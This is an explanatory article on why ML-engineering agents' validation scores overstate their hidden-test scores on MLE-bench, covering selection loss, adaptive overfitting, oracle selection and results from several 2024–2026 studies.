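# Gaps between validation and hidden-test scores when AI agents optimize machine learning systems

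## What is measured: two scores and several kinds of gap

An AI agent for machine learning engineering is a large language model inside a program that lets it write and run code and read the output. Given a dataset and a goal, such as photographs of cassava leaves and the task of identifying each plant's disease, the agent writes a script that trains a predictive model, checks how well the model does, and makes changes to improve it. It often repeats this for a day or longer before submitting one solution. That solution has one score that the agent saw while it worked and another on data the agent never had. The second score is often lower. Several research groups have measured this gap since 2024, but they do not all define the gap in the same way.

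### The loop

AIDE, an open-source agent from Weco AI, searches through a tree of Python scripts. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) breaks that search into a few operations. In a draft step, the language model writes a plan of three to five sentences and a complete script that trains a model, evaluates it and saves predictions. If the script crashes, the language model gets the error message and returns a short diagnosis with a repaired script. If the script runs, the language model next tries to improve it with exactly one measurable change, such as a new input feature, another architecture or a different training schedule.

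The program stores every script with its score, and AIDE always continues from the one with the best score so far, except when it is repairing a broken script. Toledo and colleagues also built less greedy agents. One uses Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes explores a candidate that looks worse in case it leads to a better one. Another keeps a population of candidates and recombines them. When time runs out, all of these agents submit the candidate with the highest validation score, the same score they used to guide the search.

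### Training, validation and hidden-test data

A model learns from the examples in the training set. It can score very well on them just by fitting them closely, so the agent needs other labelled examples, called the validation set, to find out whether a change helped. AIDE uses five-fold cross-validation. It divides the labelled data into five parts, trains five times with a different part left out each time, scores each model on the part left out, and averages the five scores.

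That average would be a fair estimate of performance on new data if the agent looked at it only once. But the agent checks it repeatedly and keeps whatever scores best, so experimenters hold back a further set, the hidden-test set, whose labels the agent can neither see nor query.

Papers differ in what they call these sets. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) divides the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final candidate, all separate from the hidden-test set. The agents see scores on the search portion but never its labels, and neither they nor the search process can access the last 10% until the search is over. The paper uses "validation" only for that last portion. Here, "validation score" means the score returned during the search, because an agent can test against it repeatedly.

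In mid-2024, many benchmarks for agents had no hidden test set. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) examined 17 benchmarks and found that 7 had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one. Only 5 of the 17 met the paper's stricter standard, which requires benchmarks for more general agents to hold out more unfamiliar material, such as whole tasks for an agent meant to handle any task in a domain. The paper's main example is STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on cloned websites. STeP's developers had written in rules for the particular tasks, such as adding a fixed suffix to the site's address to reach a user's profile.

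In that case, the people who built the agent did the fitting before any run began. The hidden labels in each task protect only against fitting by the agent during a run, which is the concern here.

### MLE-bench

Most of the Kaggle-style measurements come from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), an offline test for agents built from 75 finished competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those organised by Kaggle's users, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The 75 they kept cover images, text, sound, tables and other kinds of data. They graded these by how long an experienced engineer would need for a sensible solution, excluding model training time: 22 are low in complexity (under two hours), 38 medium (two to ten hours) and 15 high.

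Kaggle often keeps its test labels private even after a competition has closed. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new hidden test set from the public training data, usually 10% of it. Where 10% made no sense, they held out a different portion, such as the final seven days of transactions for a fashion-recommendation task and three of the eight labelled samples for a kidney-segmentation task. A hidden-test score computed on three samples is a rough measurement, so a large gap on a single task may be partly noise.

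MLE-bench also requires training and test data to come from the same distribution, so new kinds of examples in the hidden test set should not, in principle, cause a gap. Some engineering benchmarks do test on new kinds of examples.

Human contestants on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day and see a score each time on a public leaderboard. Agents on MLE-bench can check the format of a submission file on a local server as often as they like, but the server never returns a score. They have no official validation set, so they must set aside part of their training data for validation and write the code that computes the score. In the experiments of Toledo and colleagues, a second language model, GPT-4o, then reads the score from the printed output. An error at either step can make the validation score wrong.

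For the final grade, Chan and colleagues compare the hidden-test score with the competition's private leaderboard, which Kaggle computes on data that contestants got no feedback on. They chose it because they had found human submissions that overfitted to the public leaderboard. Medals follow Kaggle's rules, which award bronze to the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 places in those with 250 to 999 teams, and the top 10% in those with 1,000 or more. The main metric is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn at least bronze. The comparison is slightly inexact because the people on the leaderboard were scored on the original test data, while the agent is usually scored on a new split. Chan and colleagues checked that sample and gold-medal submissions scored consistently on both.

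The best result in the 2024 paper was a medal in 16.9% of competitions, achieved by OpenAI's o1-preview running inside AIDE. By February 2026, the top score on the leaderboard that OpenAI keeps in the benchmark's code repository was 77.8%, although the developers of that entry acknowledge that their agent used leaked test labels. The best entry without such a note scored 61.3%. Leaks make the gap between validation and hidden-test scores harder to interpret. In one task, on requests for free pizza, a single data field reveals the outcome, so the hidden-test score has little to do with how well a model generalises.

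Running all 75 competitions for 24 hours each takes 1,800 GPU-hours per attempt, so most researchers use a subset. MLE-bench Lite consists of the 22 low-complexity competitions. Toledo and colleagues used it because results varied so much between runs that they preferred many repetitions on fewer tasks. The other common subset, MLE-bench-30, comes from the GPT-5 system card, a report on the model's capabilities and safety. OpenAI picked 30 "interesting and diverse" competitions from those under 50 GB and under 10 hours. Five are low in complexity, 20 medium and 5 high. OpenAI still used the same selection rule and number of competitions in the GPT-5.5 card in April 2026. Medal rates on the two subsets are not comparable, because Lite contains only easy tasks and MLE-bench-30 contains mostly harder ones.

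### Four quantities

Take one run of an agent. Write V(c) for the validation score of a candidate c and T(c) for its hidden-test score, with higher numbers better (for error measures, flip the sign). Let s be the candidate with the highest V, which is the one the agent submits. Then:

score gap = V(s) − T(s)

Toledo and colleagues call the difference between the validation and hidden-test scores the generalization gap. A positive gap means the validation score was too high. Someone reading the agent's own report can use the gap to judge how far to mark down the reported score.

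selection loss = max T(c) − T(s)

The maximum is taken over every candidate in the run, so selection loss is never negative. It measures how much hidden-test score was lost by selecting on validation score. To compute it, an experimenter has to score all the candidates on the hidden-test set and pick the best. This is called oracle selection, and an agent could not do it in a real run. Toledo and colleagues found that oracle selection would have raised their agents' medal rates by roughly 9 to 13 percentage points.

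They also ran searches that used hidden-test scores from the first step. That experiment measures more than the effect of a better final choice, because better guidance also changes which candidates the search produces.

A line of algebra connects the two quantities:

score gap = [V(s) − max T(c)] + selection loss

The term in brackets is the amount by which the winning validation score exceeds the best hidden-test score in the run. It can be negative, in which case the selection loss is larger than the score gap. If every validation score rose by five points, this term and the score gap would both grow by five, but the selection loss would not change because the candidates would stay in the same order.

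On benchmarks with medals there is a version of the score gap that counts runs. With m for the score that earns bronze in a given competition:

perceived medal rate = share of runs in which V(s) ≥ m

actual medal rate = share of runs in which T(s) ≥ m

Toledo and colleagues plot the medal rates based on validation scores and on test scores over the hours of a search. The distance between the two curves depends only on runs in which the medal threshold falls between the two scores. A run whose validation accuracy is ten points higher than its test accuracy doesn't add to that distance if both scores clear the threshold.

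The last quantity deals with a nuisance that the others ignore. Two sets of data can differ in difficulty by chance or by design, and then any solution will show a gap, including one that nobody selected for anything. Let a be the agent's solution and r a fixed reference solution that nobody tuned on the validation set:

excess gap = [V(a) − T(a)] − [V(r) − T(r)]

If the hidden set is simply harder than the validation set, the reference solution loses points too, and subtracting its gap from the agent's removes that loss. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both scores by about the same amount. A much stronger solution might lose fewer points than the reference on hard examples, or more if its strength came from details specific to the validation data. The reference's gap also has sampling error, which can be large when the hidden set is small.

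### Two pools of candidates

Suppose two agents each produce three candidates, with accuracy as the score. The numbers are invented.

| Pool | Candidate | Validation score | Hidden-test score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| One | B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| One | C | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Two | D | 0.851 | 0.840 | 0.011 |
| Two | E | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.000 |
| Two | F | 0.849 | 0.852 | −0.003 |

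In pool one, the agent submits A, whose validation score of 0.90 overstates its hidden-test accuracy by 8 points. A also has the highest hidden-test score of the three, so the selection loss is zero. The 8-point gap does not prove that the agent overfitted. If a reference solution scored 0.75 on the validation data and 0.68 on the hidden data, its gap would be 7 points and the agent's excess gap would be 1 point.

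In pool two, the agent submits D, which has a much smaller gap of 1.1 points. F would have scored 0.852 on the hidden-test set, so the selection loss is 1.2 points, slightly more than the gap. (The bracketed term is 0.851 − 0.852, or minus 0.1 points, and adding 1.2 gives the gap of 1.1.) If the medal line is 0.845, D misses it while E and F both clear it. The agent therefore loses a medal by choosing D, whose validation score is only one or two thousandths higher than theirs.

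With the same medal line, pool one also shows a perceived medal (0.90) but no actual one (0.82), and none of its candidates would have earned one. The difference between perceived and actual medal rates counts one such medal in each pool, even though a better choice of candidate could have earned a medal only in pool two.

### Why the units do not mix

Medals are all-or-nothing, and partly for that reason Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer percentile rank as their main measure. If a leaderboard has N entries and a solution would have come in at place R,

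percentile rank = (N − R) / (N − 1) × 100

On a leaderboard of 1,001 teams, the last bronze medal goes to place 100, which is only 0.1 points of percentile rank above place 101. Falling from place 102 to place 900 lowers a team's percentile rank by about 80 points but doesn't affect medals, because neither place earns one. The bronze cutoff is near the 90th percentile in a competition of that size and near the 60th in one with fewer than 250 teams.

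How much a given change in accuracy affects rank varies just as much. OpenAI's list of known problems includes three competitions, all in Lite, where the top score is barely different from the median. Losing a few thousandths there can move a solution down past half the field, while the same loss on a sparse leaderboard may not change its rank. Raw scores can't be combined across competitions either, because one uses accuracy and another uses an error measure with no upper bound.

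A gap of 8 accuracy points, a loss of 8 points in medal rate and a drop of 8 points in percentile rank are different findings, and averaging them would be meaningless.

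## How large a gap ordinary selection produces

Suppose an agent trains 100 models, each of which would classify 80% of new cases correctly. The agent scores each model on 1,000 validation examples and keeps the one with the highest score. If the models' errors are unrelated, the highest score will be about 83%, even though the models are equally good and the agent has not cheated.

### The best of many noisy scores

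A model with true accuracy p gets a slightly different score on every fresh set of n examples. The typical size of that chance deviation, the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 1.26 percentage points

The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard errors above the mean on average. The winner's expected validation score is therefore 80 + 2.5 × 1.26, or about 83.2%. Its luck on the validation examples does not carry over to new data, so its expected hidden-test score is still 80%, and the expected gap is 3.2 points. With 10,000 validation examples, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and the expected gap to 1 point.

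The same calculation for other sizes gives these expected gaps, in percentage points (the normal approximation is rough for 100 examples):

| Candidates | 100 validation examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.0 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so ten times the data cuts it to about a third. It grows much more slowly with the number of candidates, k, roughly as √(2 ln k). The best of a million independent candidates would score only 4.9 standard errors too high, or about 6 points with 1,000 examples.

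All the models here are equally good, so the choice among them does not affect true accuracy. An experimenter would still measure a selection loss, because oracle selection takes the highest of 100 noisy hidden-test scores, and on a hidden set of 1,000 examples that maximum is also about 83.2%. Luck of this kind could explain some of the 9 to 13 points of medal rate that Toledo and colleagues' agents would have gained from oracle selection.

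Real candidates are rarely independent. Chance affects the scores of two models that make the same mistakes in the same way, so trying both adds little to the maximum score. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected gap shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), and a correlation of 0.9 reduces the 3.2 points to 1. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that image classifiers are very similar to one another, and that this allows a test set to be reused more times, both in theory and in experiments. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, found strong correlation between scores in a Kaggle contest on photo quality with 200 teams. When they split the private test data at random in different ways, the top 50 scores mostly rose and fell together.

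Candidates also differ in true quality, and then the winner owes more of its lead to merit. Write σ for the standard error, τ for the standard deviation of true accuracy among the candidates, and m for the expected maximum in standard deviations (2.5 for 100 candidates). If both are normally distributed,

expected score gap = m σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

expected loss of true accuracy = m (τ − τ² / √(σ² + τ²))

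With σ at 1.26 points and τ at 5, the gap is only 0.8 points, and the chosen model is 0.4 points worse than the best one. This loss is largest, at just under 1 point, when true accuracies vary by about 1 point. In this setting, a gap of 2 or 3 points can occur even when the chosen model is nearly as good as the best one.

### When later tries build on earlier scores

So far, no candidate has depended on the scores of the ones before it. For a list of k candidates fixed in advance, Blum and Hardt start from a standard bound:

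probability that any of the k scores is off by more than ε ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

The bound allows an error that grows like √(log k / n), which matches the slow growth in the table. It no longer applies when earlier scores influence later candidates, and the error can then grow like √(k/n).

Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack on a leaderboard for a yes-or-no prediction task. The attacker submits many random lists of labels, keeps those that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them for each example, which combines their small advantages. In the paper's simulation, 4,000 labels determined the leaderboard score and another 8,000 served as a fresh test. As submissions increased, the vote's leaderboard score rose steadily, but its accuracy on the fresh test stayed at chance. With 500 submissions, the vote should score about 58% on the 4,000 leaderboard labels, while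 keeping only the best of the 500 lists would give about 52.4%.

An agent that is trying to build a good model can drift into a mild version of this attack. Suppose AIDE tries a series of changes to its best script that don't improve the model, and each change alters the predictions on nine of 1,000 validation examples. If each of those predictions is as likely to become right as wrong, the score moves up or down by about 0.3 points, and AIDE keeps the change whenever the score rises. After 50 tries, the validation score will have risen by about 6 points if the changes affected different examples. Picking the best of 50 independent models would inflate it by 2.8 points.

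Blum and Hardt also give an algorithm that limits the gap, the Ladder, which reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin and otherwise repeats the old one. Its error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever the contestant does, because there is room for only a few clear improvements and the contestant learns little from the remaining tries. People who act only on clear improvements get much of the same protection without the software. A greedy agent that accepts any rise, however small, applies no such margin. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, prove a related bound for agents that learn only whether each try beat the best so far.

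### Test sets that people reused for years

For about a decade, researchers tuned image classifiers against the same test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original collection procedures to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

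The later models lost less accuracy than the earlier ones, even though more rounds of tuning had gone into them. If tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell by 2.9 points, and an older method based on random features fell by 12.5. Using the older method as the reference would give the best model a misleading excess gap of −9.6 points.

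Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They had asked crowd workers to pick out the images that showed a given class, and built three versions of the new ImageNet set that differed in how often workers had picked each image. The images in all three were correctly labelled, but average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points relative to the old set. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found a statistical bias in how such replications match new images to old ones. Correcting for it left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

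This evidence can't exclude overfitting that inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing for it would probably require new data from exactly the same distribution. Kaggle comes close to providing such data because it usually splits each test set at random between the public and private leaderboards.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. For the 34 competitions that used accuracy, they averaged public minus private accuracy over all submissions. Most of these averages lay between −2 and +2 percentage points, spread about evenly around zero. Five competitions had larger averages, and each had a visible defect. One had not split its data properly at random,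 and another had taken about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. A third had 90 public test examples, and the last two had 209 and 100 private test examples.

Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of submissions by public score, because an average over all submissions is weak evidence about the winners. Of the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, two showed clear deviations of about 1 point, in opposite directions. Large differences between the two scores were generally more common than random splitting would produce, and most common among the top entries. Similar models submitted by many teams could explain some of this, but mild overfitting is likely in a few competitions.

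Large test sets explain much of this good result. The competition with the most entries had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. Picking the best of that many independent, equally good entries would inflate the winning score by less than half a percentage point. The Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge is more informative, with 24,532 submissions, 59,657 public examples and accuracies around 55%. Chance alone would inflate the scores of the top tenth of such entries by about 0.4 points on average, but the observed inflation was about 1 point. Tuning to the leaderboard may explain the difference, or the public and private parts of the test set may have differed slightly. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

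Small changes in score can still reorder a leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, in which the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team had said it adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. But a fall in rank is weak evidence of overfitting by itself, because noise alone can move a team many places when many teams have nearly the same score. Roelofs and colleagues left ranks out of their analysis for this reason.

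### Automatic tuning

Hyperparameter tuning is closer to what an agent does. A program tries many settings of a learning algorithm, such as the depth of a decision tree, and keeps the one with the best validation score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) re-analysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies that had recorded both validation and hidden-test scores.

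They define overtuning as how much worse the final setting did on hidden data than the best of the "leaders", the settings that held the top validation score at some point in the run. Overtuning can't exceed the selection loss, because the leaders are only some of the candidates. To compare runs, they divided overtuning by the largest improvement any leader made over the first setting. A value of 0 means no overtuning, and a value above 1 means the final setting was worse than the first one tried.

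About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and about 10% had an overtuning ratio above 1. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the hidden-test score by less than 0.001, because the ratio is unstable there. Overtuning varied widely across the seven sources. One had almost none, while two others had it in more than half of their runs and had ratios above 1 in more than 15%.

One of the seven, by Schneider and colleagues, systematically varied the amount of data and the validation method, with 500 random settings per run. For a simple linear model with 500 labelled examples, a fifth of them set aside for validation, they estimate a score gap of 3.0 accuracy points and a selection loss of 1.1. Choosing the best of 500 independent candidates, all with a true accuracy of 80%, on those 100 validation examples would have produced a gap of about 12 points. The real gap is much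 smaller, probably because the settings of one algorithm are so alike. Retraining the final model on all 500 examples also helped its hidden-test score. In their statistical model, repeating five-fold cross-validation five times lowers the gap by 2.8 points on average, and having 5,000 examples instead of 500 lowers it by 2.6.

They also found that, when each setting was scored on a single validation split using AUC (a measure of ranking quality, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), drawing a new random split for every setting increased the score gap by 0.055 but improved the choice of setting, reducing the selection loss by 0.006. The gap probably grew because the candidates are similar, so they share much of the same luck on a fixed split. With a new split for each setting, their luck varies more, and the highest score contains more of it.

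*Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) separates the effect of adaptation from that of plain selection by comparing random search, which ignores earlier scores, with Bayesian optimization, which uses them to predict where good settings lie. Each method tried 250 settings per search and ran 100 searches on each of 64 datasets. With a single validation set (500 examples for the larger datasets), the settings chosen by Bayesian optimization had an average gap of 3.3 points on 29 two-class datasets and 2.9 on 19 datasets with more classes, with a median of 2.3 in both groups. For comparison, the best of 250 independent candidates, each with a true accuracy of 80%, would score about 5 points too high on 500 examples.

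Averaging the gaps of all settings proposed at a given step, whether or not they were selected, isolates the effect of adaptation. This average should stay near zero in random search. In Bayesian optimization on the Adult dataset, it climbed to about 0.8 points by the last steps. The growth in gaps over the search was statistically significant on 25 of the 29 classification datasets with two classes and 16 of the 19 with more, but on only 3 of 16 datasets with numerical targets.

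Larger validation sets reduced the gap less for Bayesian optimization, which learns from earlier scores, than for random search. On the Adult dataset, the gap from Bayesian optimization was 1.1 times that from random search with 100 validation examples and 3.3 times with 5,000. Schröder and colleagues still found that Bayesian optimization chose better models than random search, despite its larger gap.

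### Applying the baselines to agents

Agents such as AIDE resemble Bayesian optimization more than random search, since they read earlier scores and build on the best script. They can also try far more candidates than a human contestant can submit. But going from 100 independent candidates to 10,000 only raises the expected gap from 2.5 standard errors to 3.9. Luck among independent tries can't explain an average gap of seven or eight standard errors, so something else must contribute, such as many small changes tuned to the same examples, a difference between the two datasets, or an error in the validation score.

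It is harder to say how similar an agent's candidates will be. An agent can switch to a different kind of model, which tuning software with a fixed list of settings can't do. Greater variety lets candidates' scores differ more by chance, which widens the gap, but it also makes their real quality differ more, which narrows it. Repeated small edits to one script keep candidates alike but risk the slow accumulation described above.

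The older studies are least informative about scoring errors. Kaggle scores the public and private parts with the same official code. Its records don't include the scores that contestants computed on their own training data, which would be the closest match to an agent's validation score. When an agent makes a mistake in its own validation code, more examples don't average it out, and selection favours any mistake that raises the score. If one of 100 otherwise equal candidates has a bug that adds 10 points, it will be selected almost every time, and the gap will be about 10 points whether the validation set has 1,000 examples or 100,000.

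## What choosing by validation score costs in Kaggle-style tasks

Toledo and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) found that in about one run in ten, the agent they were testing had already written a solution good enough for a Kaggle medal but submitted a different one that had a higher validation score. They also separate the medals lost in this final choice from those lost earlier, when misleading scores steer the search towards worse candidates.

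### The agents and the runs

Toledo and colleagues tested agents on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite. Each run lasted 24 hours on one H200 GPU, with a four-hour limit on each script. In the main experiments, the agents used DeepSeek R1, an open-weight language model, to write code. Each agent had 20 runs per competition, or 440 in total. Toledo and colleagues also ran OpenAI's o3 10 times per competition, but the comparisons below use R1. The agents could have ranked differently if each had been run only three times per competition, the minimum that MLE-bench's developers recommend.

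In every prompt for a new or improved solution, Toledo and colleagues asked for a five-fold cross-validation score and for an evaluation consistent with earlier attempts. But each solution's script contained its own validation code, so the scores of two solutions could come from different splits of the data.

Toledo and colleagues ran two greedy search agents, AIDE and one with rewritten prompts. They designed the new prompts to elicit simple ideas first and more elaborate ones later, list only the earlier attempts to change the same script, and encourage longer reasoning. The tree-search and evolutionary agents also use the new prompts.

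The tree-search agent walks down its tree of scripts and at each fork takes the branch v with the highest value of

Q(v) + c √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Here Q(v) is the average validation score in that branch, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N(v) is the number of visits to the branch, and N(u) is the number of visits to the fork above it. The square root gives rarely visited branches a bonus, and the constant c, usually 0.25, sets the size of that bonus. The formula omits a tiny term that prevents division by zero. The agent then writes five new scripts based on the script it has reached.

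The evolutionary agent picks parents from its population with probability proportional to their validation scores, then improves one parent or combines two. The new scripts replace the lowest-scoring members of the population.

AIDE won medals in 39.6% of its runs, greedy search with the new prompts in 45.5%, and tree search in 47.7%. With AIDE's original prompts, neither tree search nor evolutionary search did noticeably better than greedy search.

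### Where the loss occurs

An agent normally uses validation scores both to guide its search and to choose its submission. Toledo and colleagues compared this with two variants. In the first, the agent still searches using validation scores, but an oracle chooses the submission by its test score. In the second, both steps use test scores.

| Agent | Gain in medal rate when test scores do both jobs | Share of that gain from the final choice alone |
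|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 9.4 points | all |
| Evolutionary search | 12.4 points | all, or nearly all |
| Greedy search, new prompts | 15 points | more than 60% |
| AIDE | 16.6 points | more than 60% |

When the oracle made only the final choice, medal rates rose by 9 to 11.6 points, which is 40 to 51 of each agent's 440 runs. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 9 to 13 points. If 11.6 is the true upper limit, the final choice leaves at least 0.8 of the evolutionary agent's 12.4 points unexplained.)

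For tree search and evolutionary search, nearly all of the measured loss comes from the final choice among candidates. Validation scores led these agents to candidates about as good as the ones they found with test scores. The greedy agents also lost points during the search, between 3.4 and 6 with the new prompts and between 5 and 6.6 for AIDE, based on the figures above. A plausible reason is that a greedy agent builds on one script at a time, so it can spend hours on a script with a falsely high score before another one overtakes it. Tree search and evolutionary search keep other scripts available to build on.

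The evidence for this difference is weak, though. Searching with test scores requires new runs, and with 440 runs per condition, the difference between two medal rates has a standard error of up to 3.4 percentage points. The greedy agents' extra loss is one or two times that standard error, and tree search could have a loss of a few points that was too small for the experiment to detect.

Oracle selection would add 11.6 points to tree search's 47.7% medal rate, but in about 41% of runs no candidate would have earned a medal. This agent therefore missed far more medals by failing to write a good enough solution than by submitting the wrong one.

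### The top three candidates

Toledo and colleagues also checked how far down the validation ranking the best solutions were. They took the k candidates with the highest validation scores and used the best test score among them. With k = 3, the agents gained an additional "10%", which presumably means 10 percentage points, like the paper's other figures. If so, choosing the top three's best test score gained nearly as much as the oracle selection from all the candidates. Three candidates picked at random did worse, so the validation ranking is informative about test scores.

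The agents' validation scores were therefore a good way to find a shortlist but a poor way to choose the best candidate from it. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) similarly reports that scores from internal data splits predicted test performance with only 72.2% accuracy.

An agent can't win the extra medals by itself, because picking the best of the three requires their hidden-test scores. A benchmark that accepted three submissions would award those medals, but it would also give each agent three chances to score well by luck.

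### Does the pattern show overfitting?

Toledo and colleagues conclude that their agents overfit systematically. Their argument rests on three observations:

1. Over the 24 hours, the perceived medal rate (based on validation scores) keeps rising.
2. AIDE's actual medal rate levels off and even falls slightly.
3. An oracle that chooses from the same candidates by test score wins more medals.

The perceived rate was almost bound to rise, because the agent always chooses the candidate with the highest validation score so far, and that maximum never goes down. It would rise whether the agent was making real progress, fitting chance patterns in its validation data, or assigning scores at random. The rise is therefore informative only when compared with the flat actual rate.

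Ordinary selection can explain a flat actual rate, since picking the luckiest of many equally good candidates leaves true quality where it was. It has more trouble with a fall. By the formulas of the previous section, the winner's expected true accuracy exceeds the average candidate's by

m τ² / √(σ² + τ²)

The expected maximum, m, grows with the number of candidates, so more tries should help a little or make no difference. The actual rate can fall only if the later winners are worse than the ones they replace.

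Adaptive overfitting could cause that, if an agent's edits suit the validation examples at the expense of all other data. A few badly wrong scores could also cause it, because the longer a search runs, the more likely it is that a candidate with a bug in its validation code ranks first and stays there.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) reports a similar decline in a genomics task where no attempt built on an earlier one. Its agents wrote independent one-shot solutions, which the experimenters scored on a small proxy test and on the full benchmark. In a pool of 114 attempts, the one with the highest proxy score was defective. When the experimenters drew more attempts from this pool and chose the one with the highest proxy score, they picked the defective one more often, and the expected benchmark score of their choice fell. In another pool of 83 attempts with no such defect, drawing more attempts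 never lowered the expected score. The proxy test used synthetic data, so it differed from the benchmark more than a random split would. The result still shows that hidden scores can fall without any adaptation. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2025 paper, later attributed the decline in these agents to unreliable scoring.

### Luck in the oracle's favour

The third observation is the easiest to misread because an oracle's score partly reflects luck on the hidden set, as with the 100 equally good models earlier. A medal line can magnify the effect of that luck. Suppose a run's three best candidates all have a true accuracy one standard error below the bronze line. Each has a 16% chance of clearing the line on the hidden test set by luck. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the three clears it, and with ten such candidates the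 chance rises to 82%.

Luck probably explains only part of the gain of 9 to 11.6 points. In the example, choosing the best of three adds about 25 points to the chance of a medal, so about 40% of all runs would have to be in that position to produce a gain of 10 points. If the candidates were exactly on the medal line, 27% of runs would be enough. The required share would be higher if the candidates were similar to one another. It is unlikely that so many runs end this close to a medal line.

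In the runs guided by test scores from the start, the agent adapts to the test labels for 24 hours, so the test set becomes its validation set and no hidden data remain. The resulting medal rate is therefore a perceived one, measured on the same data that guided the search. Greedy agents gained the most in this condition, perhaps because accurate guidance helps them most, or perhaps because greedy search overfits fastest to the data that guide it.

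A second hidden set would help show whether a candidate scored well through merit or luck. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to choosing among several ways of running a language model on each question. It calls a hindsight oracle over many candidates "a multiple-comparisons trap". On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, two thirds of the programs that had passed the search's checks failed when the answer options were reordered. The paper therefore runs every candidate twice and credits the oracle only if the same candidate is right both times. This estimate is cautious because a good candidate that is unlucky in one run earns no credit. On MLE-bench, an experimenter could choose a candidate with one half of the hidden labels and grade it with the other, although the halves would be very noisy in competitions with small test sets.

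### Runs of up to five days

If overfitting had stopped progress within a day, extra time should not have helped. Toledo and colleagues repeated the experiment with much longer time limits and 10 runs per competition. They tracked medal rates for 90 hours, and some comparisons of perceived and actual rates covered up to 120 hours.

AIDE stayed on its plateau, while greedy search and tree search with the new prompts both kept improving well past 24 hours. Tree search began to decline after about 50 hours. Greedy search continued to improve until its actual medal rate peaked at about 53%, 6 points above the best 24-hour result, and then declined too. Their perceived medal rates kept climbing throughout. The gap between perceived and actual rates was smaller for these two agents than for AIDE after one day, but about as large by the end.

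AIDE's early plateau therefore can't be a general limit on agents that select by validation score, because better prompts delayed it by a day or more. The later declines do support the view that long searches eventually go wrong, whether through overfitting or bad scores. Chance probably raised the 53% a little, because it is the highest point of a curve based on 220 runs.

### Selection loss in newer agents

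Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, report both validation-chosen and oracle-chosen results for agents built on GLM 5.2, a 2026 open-weight model. Their basic agent, Malena, is a single 24-hour session in which the model reads files, runs commands and registers a submission whenever it likes. They compared it with versions that add helper agents or run three sessions in parallel, on 14 MLE-bench competitions:

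| Set-up | Medal rate, chosen by validation score | Medal rate, chosen by oracle | Loss in medal rate | Loss in percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 55.7% | 60.4% | 4.7 points | 2.8 points |
| One session with helper agents | 45.2% | 47.0% | 1.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Three parallel sessions | 52.4% | 60.7% | 8.3 points | 4.0 points |
| Three parallel sessions that exchange messages | 33.3% | 53.0% | 19.7 points | 9.7 points |

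The loss was larger when measured by medal rate than by leaderboard position in three of the four set-ups, and smaller in the one with helper agents. A loss of 10 points in medal rate, like the one in the 2025 experiments, may therefore correspond to a much smaller fall on the leaderboard. The 95% confidence intervals on these medal rates are 14 to 19 points wide, so only the largest differences in the table deserve much weight.

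Three sessions produced better candidates by percentile rank, but the final submissions were hardly better because the selection loss also grew. The loss was largest when the sessions could exchange messages. In that setup, the best candidates were nearly as good as a single session's, but the chosen submissions were far worse. One possible cause is that each session writes its own validation code, which favors candidates from the session with the most generous scoring.

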